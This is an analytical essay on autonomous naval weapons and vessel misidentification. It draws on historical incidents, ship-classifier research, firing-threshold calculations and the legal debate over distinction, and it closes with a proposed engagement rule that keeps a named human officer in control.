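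Navies have also used the word "research" for ships that collect intelligence. In June 1967 Israeli aircraft and torpedo boats attacked the USS *Liberty*, which the US Navy called a technical research ship, and killed 34 people. Israel said it had mistaken the ship for an enemy vessel, partly because its sailors had put the ship's speed at about 30 knots when it was moving at about five. Many survivors reject that explanation. In January 1968 North Korea seized the USS *Pueblo*, officially an environmental research ship. These cases give navies a reason to distrust the label, but they aren't examples of a weapon or crew mistaking a scientific ship for a threat, because neither ship was on the kind of mission that the law protects.

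A ship with a dead engine drifts. If it has also lost electrical power, it may show no lights, send no AIS signal and not answer radio calls. A crew that can still steer will head for the nearest ship, which in a war may be a warship, and rescuers may then approach the same place in small, fast boats. A rule that flags silent vessels approaching a warship will flag some of these vessels as well as attackers.

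A surrendering warship poses a different problem, because it is the type of ship the rule describes. Its crew might haul down the flag, hoist a white one, stop the engines or take to the lifeboats. A camera might recognise a white flag in good light, but a microphone would detect only that the engines had stopped, which could equally mean a breakdown or an ambush.

### The bay order applied to protected vessels

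Suppose the trigger rule for the bay has a thirty-metre length limit and a signature list containing a common make of diesel engine and the radar outline of the enemy's patrol boats.

This rule doesn't cover small attackers, so the engineer adds a clause about suspicious behaviour. The weapon will now also fire at a vessel of any size if it isn't broadcasting AIS and either stays in one small patch for an hour or heads for a friendly ship at more than 20 knots. The table assumes that every vessel except the minelayer is innocently employed or has surrendered.

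| Vessel in the bay | Lawful target? | Original rule | With the added clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12-metre boat fishing in one spot, AIS off | No | Spared, too short | Attacked for loitering |
| The same boat racing home towards a warship | No | Spared, too short | Attacked for its approach |
| 50-metre trawler with a listed engine, AIS on | No | Attacked | Attacked |
| 70-metre research ship with a listed engine, AIS on | No | Attacked | Attacked |
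| 90-metre neutral freighter without power, barely drifting | No | Spared, engine silent | Attacked for loitering |
| Lifeboat heading slowly for a warship | No | Spared, too short | Spared, unless it waits there for an hour |
| Fast boat coming for survivors near a warship, no AIS | No | Spared, too short | Attacked for its approach |
| 45-metre enemy patrol boat that has surrendered | No | Attacked | Attacked |
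| 20-metre boat laying mines as it moves, AIS on | Yes | Spared, too short | Spared, AIS is on |

With the clause, the weapon makes seven wrongful attacks instead of three and still misses the minelayer. The clause would stop a bomber who rushed at a ship in a boat not transmitting AIS, as the engineer intended. But an attacker who expects such a rule can switch AIS on, which a fishing crew without the equipment can't do.

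### The Dogger Bank trawlers, 1904

In October 1904 a Russian fleet left the Baltic to fight Japan. Government agents had warned its commander, Admiral Rozhestvensky, that torpedo boats might attack on the way. On the evening of 21 October the transport *Kamchatka*, which had fallen behind with engine trouble, fired on a Swedish vessel and several others, then radioed that torpedo boats were attacking from all sides. The admiral calculated that the same boats could reach him at about one in the morning.

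At around that hour his battleships reached the Dogger Bank in the North Sea, where some thirty steam trawlers from Hull were fishing with the proper lights on. The fishermen's leader sent up a green rocket, a routine signal about which way to trawl, and this put the Russian officers on their guard. Lookouts then saw a vessel nearly two miles away that seemed unlit and was coming towards them. When a searchlight reached it, they thought they recognised a torpedo boat moving fast.

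The Russians fired for ten to twelve minutes. They killed two fishermen, wounded six, sank the trawler *Crane* and damaged five others. They also hit their own cruiser *Aurora*.

Most of the international commission that investigated the incident concluded that no torpedo boats had been nearby, though the Russian commissioner disagreed. Its report appears in the U.S. State Department's *Papers Relating to the Foreign Relations of the United States* (1905). Most of the commissioners thought the fleet's standing orders, which let an officer of the watch open fire in case of "an evident and imminent attack", were reasonable for wartime. The failure was therefore in judging that the fleet was under attack. As on the *Vincennes* in 1988, people who had been told to expect an attacker mistook an innocent contact for one.

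Modern radar would have corrected part of the mistake by showing the target's speed. A trawler towing a net moves at little more than walking pace, so if the lookouts were watching one, they badly misjudged its speed. Radar might not have helped if the first target was, as the commission thought possible, the *Aurora*, a real warship that seemed to show no light from behind.

Another Russian division had passed the same trawlers shortly before. Its commander, Admiral Fölkersam, turned a searchlight on the nearest boats at close range, saw that they were harmless and sailed on. Rozhestvensky also recognised a trawler when one appeared just ahead of his flagship, and he signalled his ships not to fire on trawlers. But the firing went on. The fleet used searchlights both to search and to point out targets, which made confusion hard to prevent.

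The fleet then left without stopping. The commissioners accepted that the admiral had enough reason to fear further danger, but most regretted that when he passed Dover he didn't tell the authorities that the trawlers needed help.

### USNS *Rappahannock*, 2012

On 16 July 2012 the American refuelling ship *Rappahannock* was about ten miles off Jebel Ali, a port in Dubai, when a 15-metre fishing boat approached its bow at more than 28 knots. Sailors fired on the boat with a heavy machine gun, killing one Indian fisherman and wounding three. *Details questioned in USNS Rappahannock shooting* (Green, 2012) reports that a survivor told diplomats the men were returning from fishing.

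*USNS Rappahannock Fires after Vessel ignores warnings* (CENTCOM, 2012), the US Navy's statement that day, called the boat's approach "deliberate". According to The National's *US Navy sailors used appropriate force in shooting off Dubai*, the later investigation cleared the sailors based on the boat's speed, its apparent collision course and its failure to respond to a laser warning and warning shots.

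The sailors had little time to find out more about the boat. Star-Advertiser's *U.S. Navy clears sailors in deadly Dubai shooting* (2013) reports that the whole encounter lasted less than two minutes and that the boat was about 23 metres away at its closest. A boat at 28 knots covers about 1.7 kilometres in two minutes. One gunner opened fire moments before being ordered to, which the investigators accepted as self-defence.

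The surviving fishermen said nobody had warned them. Dubai's police chief said early inquiries suggested that the boat was on the right course and posed no danger. The Navy investigated without help from the United Arab Emirates, so its account isn't neutral, but both sides may be honest, because a crew can fail to notice or understand a warning over the noise of its engine. The authorities later handed out flyers in Arabic, Urdu, Tamil, Hindi and Malayalam that told crews to heed lasers, flares and warning shots, which suggests that some crews hadn't known these signals.

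Commodore Amar Mahadevan, an Indian naval officer, gave the Americans the benefit of the doubt but said any modern warship had devices to determine clearly whether a threat existed (Badam, 2013, *US Navy 'should have been more careful' before firing*). That standard is hard for a supply ship to meet when it has two minutes to act. A US Navy spokesman replied that a boat approaching at 30 knots would worry any mariner and recalled the 2000 attack on the destroyer *Cole*, in which bombers in a small boat killed 17 sailors.

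A machine could measure all three of the investigation's signs, and one programmed to look for them would have fired too. It might not have fired on the bombers of the *Cole*, who reportedly drew alongside in a boat that sailors took for ordinary harbour traffic.

### The boats of 4 May 2026

American forces sank several small boats on the day they opened their guarded route through the Strait of Hormuz. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *UAE says Iran has resumed attacks* reports that Admiral Cooper of CENTCOM told reporters Iran had sent missiles, drones and boats against civilian ships, and that US helicopters had sunk six of the boats. The Aviationist's *MH-60s and AH-64 Helicopters Destroy Iranian Boats* (2026) quotes Cooper as saying the boats "were all going against commercial ships" but notes that he gave no other details of the attack. President Trump put the number sunk at seven, according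 to Al Bawaba's *Iran accuses the US of targeting civilian boats, killing 5 people*.

Iran gave a different account. A military official told the Iranian news agency Tasnim that US forces had fired on two small cargo boats carrying civilians from Khasab, on the coast of Oman, towards Iran, killing five people (Dawn's *Iranian media says US killed 5 civilians in Hormuz Strait operation* (2026)). Many outlets repeated the claim, but they relied on Tasnim, so their reports don't corroborate it. China Daily (2026) relays Tasnim's explanation that none of Iran's combat vessels had been hit and that local sources were then asked what had happened.

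The next day the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, again called the targets "six attack boats" and said US forces had dealt with them before they were any real threat. The United States had not yet answered the Iranian allegation, according to *Iran Says US Bombed Cargo Vessels, Not IRGC Boats* (2026). If Hegseth's description is accurate, the helicopter crews acted on a judgement about what the boats would do.

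Both accounts are plausible. Traders have carried goods between Khasab and Iran in small, fast boats for decades, and the Revolutionary Guards use the same kind of boat to threaten shipping. On radar, a trader crossing the strait and an attacker heading for a tanker could look alike for much of the way. Both accounts could also be partly true if civilian boats were among a larger group, though Iran's account excludes this because Tasnim claimed that no combat vessel was hit. Recordings from the helicopters' cameras, or the wrecks, would be far better evidence than either government's statement.

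If Iran is right, the dead were aboard small boats in local coastal trade, which the *San Remo Manual* exempts from attack, although lawyers might dispute whether a crossing from Oman is local. The legality of the attack would then depend on what the helicopter crews could have known and whether they had ordered the boats to stop.

### The *Narwal* and the abuse of protection

Navies have good reason to suspect fishing boats, because some do military work. Paul Heslop of the UN Mine Action Service says that a fishing boat or a dhow is enough to lay sea mines (Minard, in *Sea mines clearance*). An article from the Sasakawa Peace Foundation says that China organises fishing vessels into a militia that supports its navy, and argues that this exploits the legal protection of coastal fishing boats. If a weapon could never fire at a fishing boat, an enemy could use one to lay mines safely.

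The Argentine trawler *Narwal* is a well-documented example of such abuse. At the end of April 1982, as British warships entered the exclusion zone around the Falklands, the crew of a patrolling aircraft noticed that the trawler's movements "mirrored those of the British warships", according to the Royal Naval Association's *30 April Total Exclusion Zone comes into effect*. The frigate *Alacrity* warned it off. On 9 May the pilots of two British jets found it inside the zone again, about 50 miles from the islands' capital, and received permission to attack.

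The crew surrendered and took to a lifeboat. Of the 25 people aboard, one died and 13 were injured. A British boarding party found an Argentine naval officer and documents containing the ship's operational orders. Britain reported this to the United Nations the next day (UN Security Council's *Letter dated 10 May 1982 from the Permanent Representative* (1982)) and denied an Argentine claim that British aircraft had machine-gunned the lifeboats.

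Accounts of the bomb differ. The official British letter mentions a small bomb dropped alongside the trawler. The Royal Naval Association's *9 May Argentine spy trawler sunk* describes a 1,000-pound bomb that failed to explode but killed a man and smashed a hole in the deck. A survivor quoted in Papers Past's *Trawler crew back home* said it exploded in a cabin. The British letter, written within a day of the attack, probably understated the force used.

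Britain justified attacking the *Narwal* partly on the grounds that it was in the exclusion zone without permission, which would have applied equally to a trawler that was only fishing. Its other justification, that the *Narwal* had shadowed the fleet for days, is much stronger, because passing on the fleet's position directly helps the enemy attack it. The officer and orders found on board confirmed the suspicion, but the British found them only after the attack, so they can't have been grounds for it. The exemption for small coastal fishing boats probably didn't cover the *Narwal*, which was a 1,400-ton factory trawler.

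The attack led to more deaths later that day, when the destroyer *Coventry* shot down an Argentine army helicopter, killing its crew of three. Royal Marines History (2019) says Argentina had sent it to recover the trawler's crew after a distress signal, while the Royal Naval Association says only that it was presumably searching for the trawler. An army helicopter is normally a lawful target, and the *San Remo Manual* exempts medical aircraft only under strict conditions. On the *Coventry*'s radar, a helicopter sent to rescue fishermen would have looked like one carrying troops.

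### What could separate a fishing crew from spies or minelayers

Under the law, a fishing boat that abuses its protection loses it. In 1898 Admiral William Sampson, who commanded the American blockade of Cuba, wanted to go further and hold Spanish fishermen as prisoners because many had served in the Spanish navy and might do so again. The US navy secretary replied that Sampson could detain crews "considered likely to aid enemy" and could capture those trying to break the blockade. The French jurist Charles de Boeck, whom the US Supreme Court quoted, would have allowed harsh treatment only of boats caught abusing their protection. He warned that seizing boats as a precaution "would open the door to every abuse".

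To apply de Boeck's standard, a weapon would need evidence of the act itself. The table lists signs that a navy might look for.

| Sign | Can a sensor observe it? | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The boat follows a fleet's movements for days | Yes, if something stores and compares the tracks | Both may be following the same channel or avoiding the same storm |
| The crew drops objects overboard | Sometimes, at close range | Fishing pots, instruments and buoys also go overboard |
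| The boat transmits whenever the fleet moves | Partly, with a radio receiver | Fishing crews talk by radio all day |
| The boat shows the lights or shapes for fishing or survey work | Yes, with a camera in clear weather | A spy can display them too |
| The crew obeys an order to leave | Yes, if something gives the order and waits | An innocent crew may not hear or understand it, and a spy may obey and return |
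| Military orders or equipment are aboard | Usually only by boarding | Innocent equipment may have a military use |

Shadowing is probably the best of these signs for a machine, because detecting it requires only positions and times. A shadowing test would have picked out the *Narwal*. But suppose that five of 500 fishing boats are spying, and the test detects four of the five while wrongly flagging one in a hundred of the rest. It would flag about nine boats, five of them innocent. A patrol ship could inspect all nine, but a weapon that fired at them would kill more innocent crews than spying ones. The test would also miss a minelayer that needed only one trip.

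The patrol ship can order each of the nine boats to leave and board those that refuse. After the fighting in the Falklands ended, British forces asked Argentine fishing vessels on five occasions to leave the protection zone (Hansard's *Falkland Islands*). An unattended weapon could also broadcast such an order, but it would have to allow time for a trawler to haul in its net and for a crew to find someone who understood the language. A boat that still did not move would meet the *Rappahannock* investigation's test of ignoring a warning, and the weapon could not distinguish a crew that had refused the order from one that had never heard it.

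## Would a better classifier solve the problem?

The trigger rule for the bay uses measurements that an engineer chose, such as length and engine noise. A learned classifier is software that finds distinguishing patterns itself from labelled examples. If it could tell a trawler from a missile boat as well as an experienced sailor can, it would prevent many of the false engagements that a length limit causes. But identifying a vessel as a trawler doesn't show whether it is fishing or spying, and somebody would still have to decide how certain the identification must be before the weapon fires.

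### How a classifier learns

To build a classifier, developers collect thousands of pictures or recordings and label each one, for example as "tug" or "cargo ship". At first the software's guesses are close to random. A training program compares the guesses with the labels, adjusts the software's internal numbers to reduce the errors, and repeats this many times. When given a picture or recording of a new ship, the trained classifier produces a score for each type. Developers usually keep some of the examples out of training and use them to test the classifier, as Colijn and Podar (2025) explain in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*.

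According to *ONCship* (Cao, Zhang and Zhang, 2026), older systems for recognising ships by their underwater sound relied on features of the noise that engineers had selected, while newer ones learn the features from recordings. The designers' main task is now to choose good examples, and if they have few recordings of a type of ship, the classifier will probably recognise it badly.

### How well classifiers recognise ships

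Ship-recognition systems can perform very well in familiar conditions. *HullProbe* (2026) reports 98.4 per cent accuracy in sorting camera images into six types of ship. *Frame-to-Panorama Localization and Context-Aware Sampling for Scene-Specific Ship Detection* (2026) describes a detector adapted to a single marina with only 220 labelled images. The detector found about 90 per cent of the boats there, and about 95 per cent of its detections were correct. Its task was easier because it only had to find boats, not identify their type.

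Some high scores are misleading because the same ships appear in both the training and test data, so a classifier can do well by memorising individual ships. Hashemi, Stout and colleagues (2026), in *UniqueShip*, found that this overlap raised accuracy by 10 to 48 percentage points in two widely used collections of ship sounds. In their own collection, which had four ship types and background noise to tell apart, the best classifier was right about 66 per cent of the time on ships that were not in its training data. Adding more ships to the training data helped more than adding more hours of recording.

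*Towards Deployable Underwater Vessel Classification* (Soti, Sone and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap. The classifier scored about 99 per cent on a collection where the researchers couldn't rule out overlap between training and test recordings. On another collection, where they kept the recordings apart, the best score was 0.72 out of 1. A model with about 70 times as many adjustable numbers did no better, but it too was tiny by current standards, so the result is weak evidence of what the largest AI models could do. Navies also have recordings that they don't publish.

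Memorising individual ships could be useful to a navy that has recorded particular enemy warships. Cao and colleagues trained a classifier on 50 known vessels, and it picked the right one 53 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent by chance. This partly achieves identification, which ordinary classification can't provide, but it works only for ships already recorded.

A classifier can perform much worse on unfamiliar data. In *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification* (2026), Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues tested how well six models could distinguish cargo ships, tankers and fishing vessels in satellite radar images. One model, trained on images from one satellite system and tested on images from another, recognised 99.8 per cent of the cargo ships, none of the tankers and 0.3 per cent of the fishing vessels. Its overall accuracy was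 still 64 per cent, because about 64 per cent of the ships were cargo ships. A navy that checked only the overall figure would not notice that the model recognised almost no fishing vessels.

Small craft are hard to classify even in familiar data. The best model in that study recognised 53 per cent of fishing vessels in the sharper set of images and 37 per cent in the coarser one, whose resolution was about 20 metres. Many coastal fishing boats are shorter than that. Labelling is also a problem. *WUTDet* (2026) has more than 100,000 camera images containing 381,378 ships, all filmed around Zhoushan in China. It labels them all "ship", partly because people couldn't reliably identify the types of small, distant ships. A classifier trained only on those labels can't learn to recognise fishing boats.

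### What more training cannot supply

More data and larger models will probably raise many of these scores. They will help less with intent, because the labels don't record it. Cao and colleagues took their labels from AIS, in which a ship reports its own type. The *Narwal*, the Argentine trawler that shadowed the British fleet in 1982, would have been correctly labelled a fishing vessel. To teach a classifier to recognise spying, developers would need many examples of trawlers known to have spied and of similar trawlers known to have only fished. Governments can rarely prove what a boat was doing, and they don't always agree. The United States would label the boats it sank near Hormuz on 4 May 2026 as attackers, while Iran would label at least two boats as civilian cargo carriers.

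A ship's movements reveal something about its work, but different kinds of ships can move alike. *Machine Learning-Based Classification of Vessel Types in Straits Using AIS Tracks* (2025) found that its classifier often confused tankers with cargo ships because both passed through the Baltic on the same routes. It would be even harder to distinguish between two cargo ships on the same route if only one carried weapons.

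The vessels that most need protection are also rare in training data. The collection that Cao and colleagues assembled contains 237,238 ten-second clips of tugs (about 659 hours), but only 120 of medical vessels (20 minutes) and 18 of vessels in a special category for noncombatants (three minutes). A classifier that never recognised a medical vessel would lose only about 0.01 percentage points of overall accuracy on the labelled clips. The collection has no category for a ship in distress or a warship that has surrendered. Developers can seek out more recordings of hospital ships and give rare types extra weight in training, but they can't easily record crews surrendering in battle.

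An opponent can also change what the classifier observes. *When appearance and motion disagree* (Reifschneider, 2026) studies uncrewed attack boats disguised as civilian craft, a tactic Houthi forces have used in the Red Sea with fishing boats. A camera can correctly recognise a fishing boat and still miss the attack, so the study tests whether a boat moves as its apparent type normally does. Because no recordings of real attacks are public, Reifschneider added simulated attacks to the recorded tracks of harmless boats. The checks caught most of the direct attacks but also flagged 4.9 per cent of harmless approaches, and 12.3 per cent of those by recreational boats. An attacker can choose how the boat moves as well as how it looks, so a navy can't assume that the same patterns will hold in the next attack.

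Innocent crews change their behaviour as well. Many merchant ships in the Strait of Hormuz switched off AIS in the summer of 2026 because they feared attack, so a classifier trained on the spring's traffic might have labelled them suspicious. Colijn and Podar warn that a classifier loses accuracy as conditions in a conflict diverge from those in its training data. Retraining can correct this, but only after somebody has collected new examples and established what each one was.

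### How sure must the weapon be?

Suppose a classifier could give an accurate probability, p, that a contact is a threat. The weapon must either fire or hold fire. Let C_F be the loss from a false engagement and C_M the loss from a missed threat, and assume correct decisions incur no loss.

If the weapon fires, the chance that the contact is innocent is 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_F. If it holds fire, the expected cost is p × C_M. Firing costs less when

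p × C_M > (1 − p) × C_F

which rearranges to

p > C_F / (C_F + C_M).

The right-hand side is the firing threshold. If a false engagement is nine times as bad as a missed threat, the weapon should fire only when the probability that the target is a threat is above 90 per cent. If a missed threat is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 10 per cent.

The strength of evidence needed to reach the threshold depends on how common threats are. In the exclusion zone where 17 per cent of the remaining vessels were hostile, the odds that a vessel was hostile were 1 to 5 before any sensor reading. A 90 per cent probability means odds of 9 to 1. A sensor reading can raise the odds that far only if a hostile vessel is at least 45 times as likely as an innocent one to produce it.

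| Judgement about the two errors | Firing threshold | Evidence needed at prior odds of 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| A false engagement is nine times as bad | 90% | More than 45 to 1 for "threat" |
| Both are equally bad | 50% | More than 5 to 1 for "threat" |
| A missed threat is nine times as bad | 10% | None, because 17% is already above the threshold |

In the last row the weapon fires on location alone. It would hold fire only if the evidence favoured "innocent" by at least 1.8 to 1.

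A classifier would meet the demanding standard of 45 to 1 if it flagged 90 per cent of threats and only 2 per cent of innocent vessels. The motion checks that Reifschneider tested flagged 12.3 per cent of harmless recreational boats, so even if they caught every attacker, an alarm would be evidence of only about 8 to 1. In the zone, that would raise the probability that a vessel is a threat from 17 to about 62 per cent. This would justify sending a patrol boat to look, but not firing under a 90 per cent threshold. Reifschneider likewise recommends the checks for alerting people, not for autonomous attacks.

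The rarer threats are, the stronger the evidence must be to justify firing. In Iraq in 2003, friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. Even if shooting down a friendly aircraft were no worse than missing a missile, firing would have required evidence about 4,000 times more likely to come from a missile than from a friendly aircraft. A classifier's score also may not match the actual probability of a threat. If developers train it on equal numbers of warships and fishing boats, a score of 0.9 will exaggerate the danger in a bay where almost every vessel is a fishing boat.

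Most trigger rules don't mention probabilities or the harm from each kind of error, but they still imply a judgement about them. A rule to fire at everything in the zone makes sense only if a missed threat is more than five times as bad as a false engagement. For a mine meant to stop enemy ships in a channel where nine in ten ships are neutral, a missed threat must be more than nine times as bad. Whoever wrote the rule may never have considered this, or may have known too little about the traffic to work it out. Choosing a length limit or switching a close-in weapon to automatic mode involves the same judgement.

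No amount of training data can settle how bad each kind of error is. Suppose a boat with six people aboard approaches a warship with a crew of 300, and an attack would kill the whole crew. Counting lives alone, a missed threat is 50 times as bad as a false engagement, so the threshold for firing would be about 2 per cent. Fishermen on the boat might reasonably object that the warship creates such a low threshold simply by being there. The formula makes the judgement behind a rule visible. But the law of armed conflict also requires commanders to take feasible steps to verify that a target is military, so a rule isn't lawful just because it follows from the formula.

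Better recognition makes the choice of threshold less important. A perfect classifier would give every contact a probability of either 0 or 100 per cent, so any threshold in between would produce the same decisions. The choice matters most for uncertain contacts, and there may be many of them in crowded water.

### When the machine declines to decide

When a weapon is uncertain whether a contact is a threat, it can abstain, which means holding fire or referring the case to a person.

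Referral also has drawbacks, mainly delay and the demand on the operator's time. Suppose that a missed threat counts as a loss of 1, a false engagement as 9 and a referral as 0.1, and that the operator always decides correctly. Holding fire then gives the lowest expected loss when the probability of a threat is below 10 per cent, and firing does when it is above about 99 per cent. Everything in between should go to the operator, including every vessel in the 17 per cent zone unless other evidence changes its probability.

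If the penalty for a referral is above 0.9, referral is never worthwhile in this example. The penalty could easily be that high for a missile. When one was perhaps five seconds from the *Gravely*, waiting for an answer would have amounted to holding fire. An operator may have time to radio a slow boat several miles away or send a helicopter. A mine on the seabed usually cannot contact an operator, so it can abstain only by not exploding.

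Too many referrals can overwhelm the operator, who may dismiss a real attacker after dismissing thousands of false alarms. If 500 recreational boats approached a harbour each day, a false-alarm rate of 12.3 per cent would produce about 60 referrals a day, perhaps for years without an attacker among them.

The software also has to detect when its classification is uncertain. Awais and colleagues tested this by leaving one type of ship out of training and checking whether the models gave it a higher uncertainty score than the types they were trained on. A random score would rank the unfamiliar ship as more uncertain half the time. With tankers left out, the usual confidence measure did so 43 per cent of the time at best on one of two image sets, which is worse than chance. A measure of how far an image lay from the training examples reached 88 per cent on the same set, but only 48 per cent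 for tankers on the other. A weapon may therefore misidentify a type of ship missing from its training data and still report high confidence.

Holding fire whenever the classifier's confidence is low would protect many unusual civilian vessels, but it would also give attackers a reason to look unusual. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on what else protects the likely target. An automatic weapon can hold fire often in a harbour that patrol boats also guard, but may not be able to on a lone ship under missile attack.

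### The dispute over distinction

The ICRC and the philosopher Nathan Wood disagree about how much recognition the law requires. In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (Texas National Security Review, 2026), Wood argues that critics of autonomous weapons have misunderstood the duty of distinction.

Objects such as warships and tanks are military by nature. Others become military objectives because of their location, their use or the enemy's plans for them. A truck carrying soldiers to the front may be a lawful target during that journey and a civilian object the next day. The ICRC argues that the signs of such a change depend on context and vary too much to fit a generalised target profile. Under Additional Protocol I, an object normally used for civilian purposes is presumed to be civilian in cases of doubt.

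The ICRC treats each engagement as a separate attack that begins at activation, so the person who activates the weapon would have to foresee every such change of status. Because this is very hard, the ICRC wants a treaty that limits autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, and to situations where no civilians or civilian objects are present. A classifier that recognised every truck correctly would not be enough.

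Wood starts from the premise that the rule of distinction governs attacks, which people carry out, rather than weapons. A bomb can't tell civilians from combatants, yet using one can be lawful. The rules on proportionality and precautions also allow some attacks on military objectives even when the attacker expects civilian deaths. In Wood's view, this incidental harm can include the mistaken strikes on civilians that a weapon is known to make.

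Wood imagines an enemy command centre in a city, with five to ten civilians usually inside. A bomb would kill everyone in the building. An armed drone would recognise the soldiers by their uniforms but would probably also kill three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a broom for a rifle or a telephone for a pistol. Wood argues that both attacks are directed at the command centre and that the law would require the commander to choose the drone, since it is expected to kill fewer civilians.

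This is a good argument against judging a weapon by its mistakes alone. But in the example the attacker already knows where the military objective is, while whoever wrote the bay order knows only that an enemy ship might come. If a ferry sets off the weapon on a day when no enemy is nearby, it is hard to call the passengers incidental victims of an attack on something else.

Wood extends the argument to weapons that search an area. Anti-tank weapons might hit construction vehicles, but Wood says using them could still be lawful if destroying the enemy's tanks was vital, a more discriminate weapon was not available, and the military advantage outweighed the risk to civilians. The ICRC says that activating a weapon against troop carriers where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it would be an indiscriminate attack. These positions conflict directly, and a better classifier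 would settle the matter only if it made such mistakes so unlikely that nobody could reasonably expect them.

The ICRC's reading of what counts as an attack seems better suited to a weapon that waits for months, because the commander can't know what military advantage a strike will bring or who will be nearby. Wood's reading is more persuasive for a short operation against a known objective. Wood accepts that a weapon without limits on time and area could pose grave risks.

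Wood claims that warships have no civilian counterparts they could reasonably be confused with. This claim is much stronger for destroyers and submarines than for small craft such as the Revolutionary Guards' fast boats. The ICRC's proposal also has a weakness. Even when the intended target is military by nature, a badly drawn profile can match the wrong thing, as when Patriot's profile for anti-radiation missiles matched a British Tornado jet.

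At sea, the result of Wood's comparison also depends on the alternatives. A drone that can recognise most trawlers might kill fewer fishermen than a minefield, and on Wood's reasoning a commander choosing between the two should use the drone. But if a patrol ship could stop and inspect the same boats without undue risk, the duty to minimise civilian harm would favour sending the ship.

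## How should an engagement rule for a machine be written?

Against the table of vessels, the last version of the bay order made seven wrongful attacks and still missed a boat laying mines. A better order might read like this:

1. Fire only at the two types of boat that the enemy is known to keep in these waters, a 45-metre patrol boat and a 12-metre attack boat.
2. Fire only if the vessel is shooting, or keeps closing on a friendly ship after a warning. Being in the bay, staying in one place and sending no AIS signal don't count.
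3. This order ends after 72 hours, or sooner if I report that the last transport has sailed. Only I can renew it.
4. Hold fire if the weapon loses contact with its operator or cannot confirm its own position.
5. Unless a vessel is already shooting, warn it by radio, light and loudspeaker, and give it time to leave by the marked lane.
6. Lieutenant Marsh has the watch and can stop the weapon at any time. If nobody has the watch, the weapon stays off.

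### What each clause changes

Limiting the target class to known threats spares the trawler, the research ship and the freighter without power, because none of them is on the list. Four of the seven wrongful attacks remain. If the enemy's attack boat has the same hull as many civilian boats in the bay, the list also covers the small fishing boat, both when it is fishing and when it races home, and the fast boat coming for survivors. The list is meant to include enemy patrol boats, so it also covers the one that has surrendered.

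The military drawback of a target list is that anything not on it gets through, including a hired freighter with an enemy crew, a spying trawler like the *Narwal* and the 20-metre minelayer. The list is also only as reliable as the intelligence used to compile it.

A rule that requires evidence of hostility spares the fishing boat that stays in one spot and the patrol boat that has surrendered, since neither is shooting or approaching anyone. The boat racing home and the rescue boat are still at risk because both are heading for a warship. A sensor may also mistake a distress rocket for gunfire. At the Dogger Bank in 1904, a fisherman's green rocket put the Russian officers on their guard.

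An enemy patrol boat is a lawful target even when it is doing nothing hostile, but this clause lets it come in, look around and shoot first. The admiral could apply the clause only to the small boats, but that would put the surrendered crew back in danger. The choice depends on how bad each kind of error is, as in the formula for the firing threshold.

The expiry time limits how many encounters happen while the order is in force. It doesn't change any result in the table, which describes a single encounter with each vessel. If a harmless boat met every condition for firing about once a month, an order lasting 72 hours would produce 0.1 wrongful attacks on average, and one lasting a 90-day winter would produce three.

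Expiry also matters because the facts behind an order go out of date. Tan imagines a brigade launching a drone swarm at a particular formation of enemy tanks, spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered, and the US definitions don't make clear whether the drones may search for them one by one. In the bay, a comparable change might take days.

The drawback is that somebody has to renew the order. If headquarters forgets, the order lapses and the bay is left open. If an officer renews it every three days without checking the traffic, the effect is the same as a 90-day order.

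Requiring the weapon to hold fire when it loses contact or can't fix its position also leaves the table unchanged, but it protects vessels outside the bay. Without this clause, a drone with faulty navigation could fire on a ferry beyond the line because it had placed the ferry inside. The clause also backs up the lieutenant's power to stop the weapon, since the weapon holds fire when the lieutenant can't reach it. A gun only has to stop firing, but a mine would have to become inert, as the 1907 convention already required of mines that break their moorings. The drawback is that an enemy can disable the weapon by cutting the link.

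The warning gives the fishing boat racing home a chance to slow down or turn away, and the rescuers a chance to answer. It won't help a crew who can't hear it over the engine, or rescuers who refuse to turn away from people in the water. The navy also loses surprise and time by giving a warning. A boat doing 40 knots covers more than three nautical miles in five minutes, so the weapon would have to start warning boats a long way off, and most of those boats would be harmless. The marked lane should protect only boats on their way out, or attackers would use it to come in.

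The rescue boat's safety may then depend on Lieutenant Marsh, who can see people in the water on camera and stop the weapon. The lieutenant is also the only protection against the minelayer, so the weapon should report far more than it is allowed to attack. If a boat drops objects overboard, the weapon can alert the lieutenant, who can send a patrol boat to find out whether they are mines or crab pots.

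One reason to name a single person is that several people on the *Gettysburg* and elsewhere in its strike group could have called a halt in 2024, and nobody did so effectively. Keeping the weapon off when the post is empty also means that human control doesn't depend on procedure alone. Tan reports that Altius drones, made by the American company Anduril, can run a whole mission on their own, though the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to attack. If a restriction like that rests on procedure, a new procedure can remove it. The clause requires a trained officer on watch day and night, with a working link to the weapon.

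Together, the six clauses prevent five of the seven wrongful attacks, provided that the weapon recognises the boats correctly. Preventing the other two still depends on a crew understanding a warning or an officer reacting in time.

### Would an enemy exploit the safe defaults?

A naval officer could object that an enemy could defeat this order by jamming the link, waiting for the order to expire or arriving in a type of boat that isn't on the list. Ships that relied on the weapon would then be undefended.

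Fishing crews need to know where the lane is and what the warnings mean, but the navy can keep the list of targets and the order's end date secret because crews don't need them. An enemy can exploit a weapon that fires too readily. In a June letter, US Senator Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon was balancing rapid adoption with preventing manipulation "designed specifically to cause friendly fire or civilian harm". He also asked whether adversaries might use such incidents to undermine American access to bases and airspace in allied countries.

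The objection is strongest for point defence, where a weapon protects its own ship or base. Holding fire there can be fatal, as it may have been for 37 sailors on the *Stark*. But point defence needs fewer of these defaults. The crew is with the gun, so there is no distant operator to lose contact with. A captain who expects missiles and has nothing friendly in the way can also reasonably use automatic mode for a few minutes. The order should still include who turned on automatic mode and when it ends.

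Area denial is different because holding fire rarely kills anyone at once. If a boat slips into the bay, a patrol ship can still intercept it. The weapon also stays in place much longer, among many more innocent vessels, and usually with nobody beside it. Its default should therefore be to hold fire, and losing the link should trigger an alarm that sends a ship to investigate.

If there is no ship to send, the objection is correct that an enemy who jams the weapon may reach the transports. A weapon that kept firing without contact would shift that danger to fishing crews, who have no part in the war and no way to know that the link is down. The admiral can reduce the danger to the transports by moving them or finding an escort, but the fishing crews can't do anything comparable.

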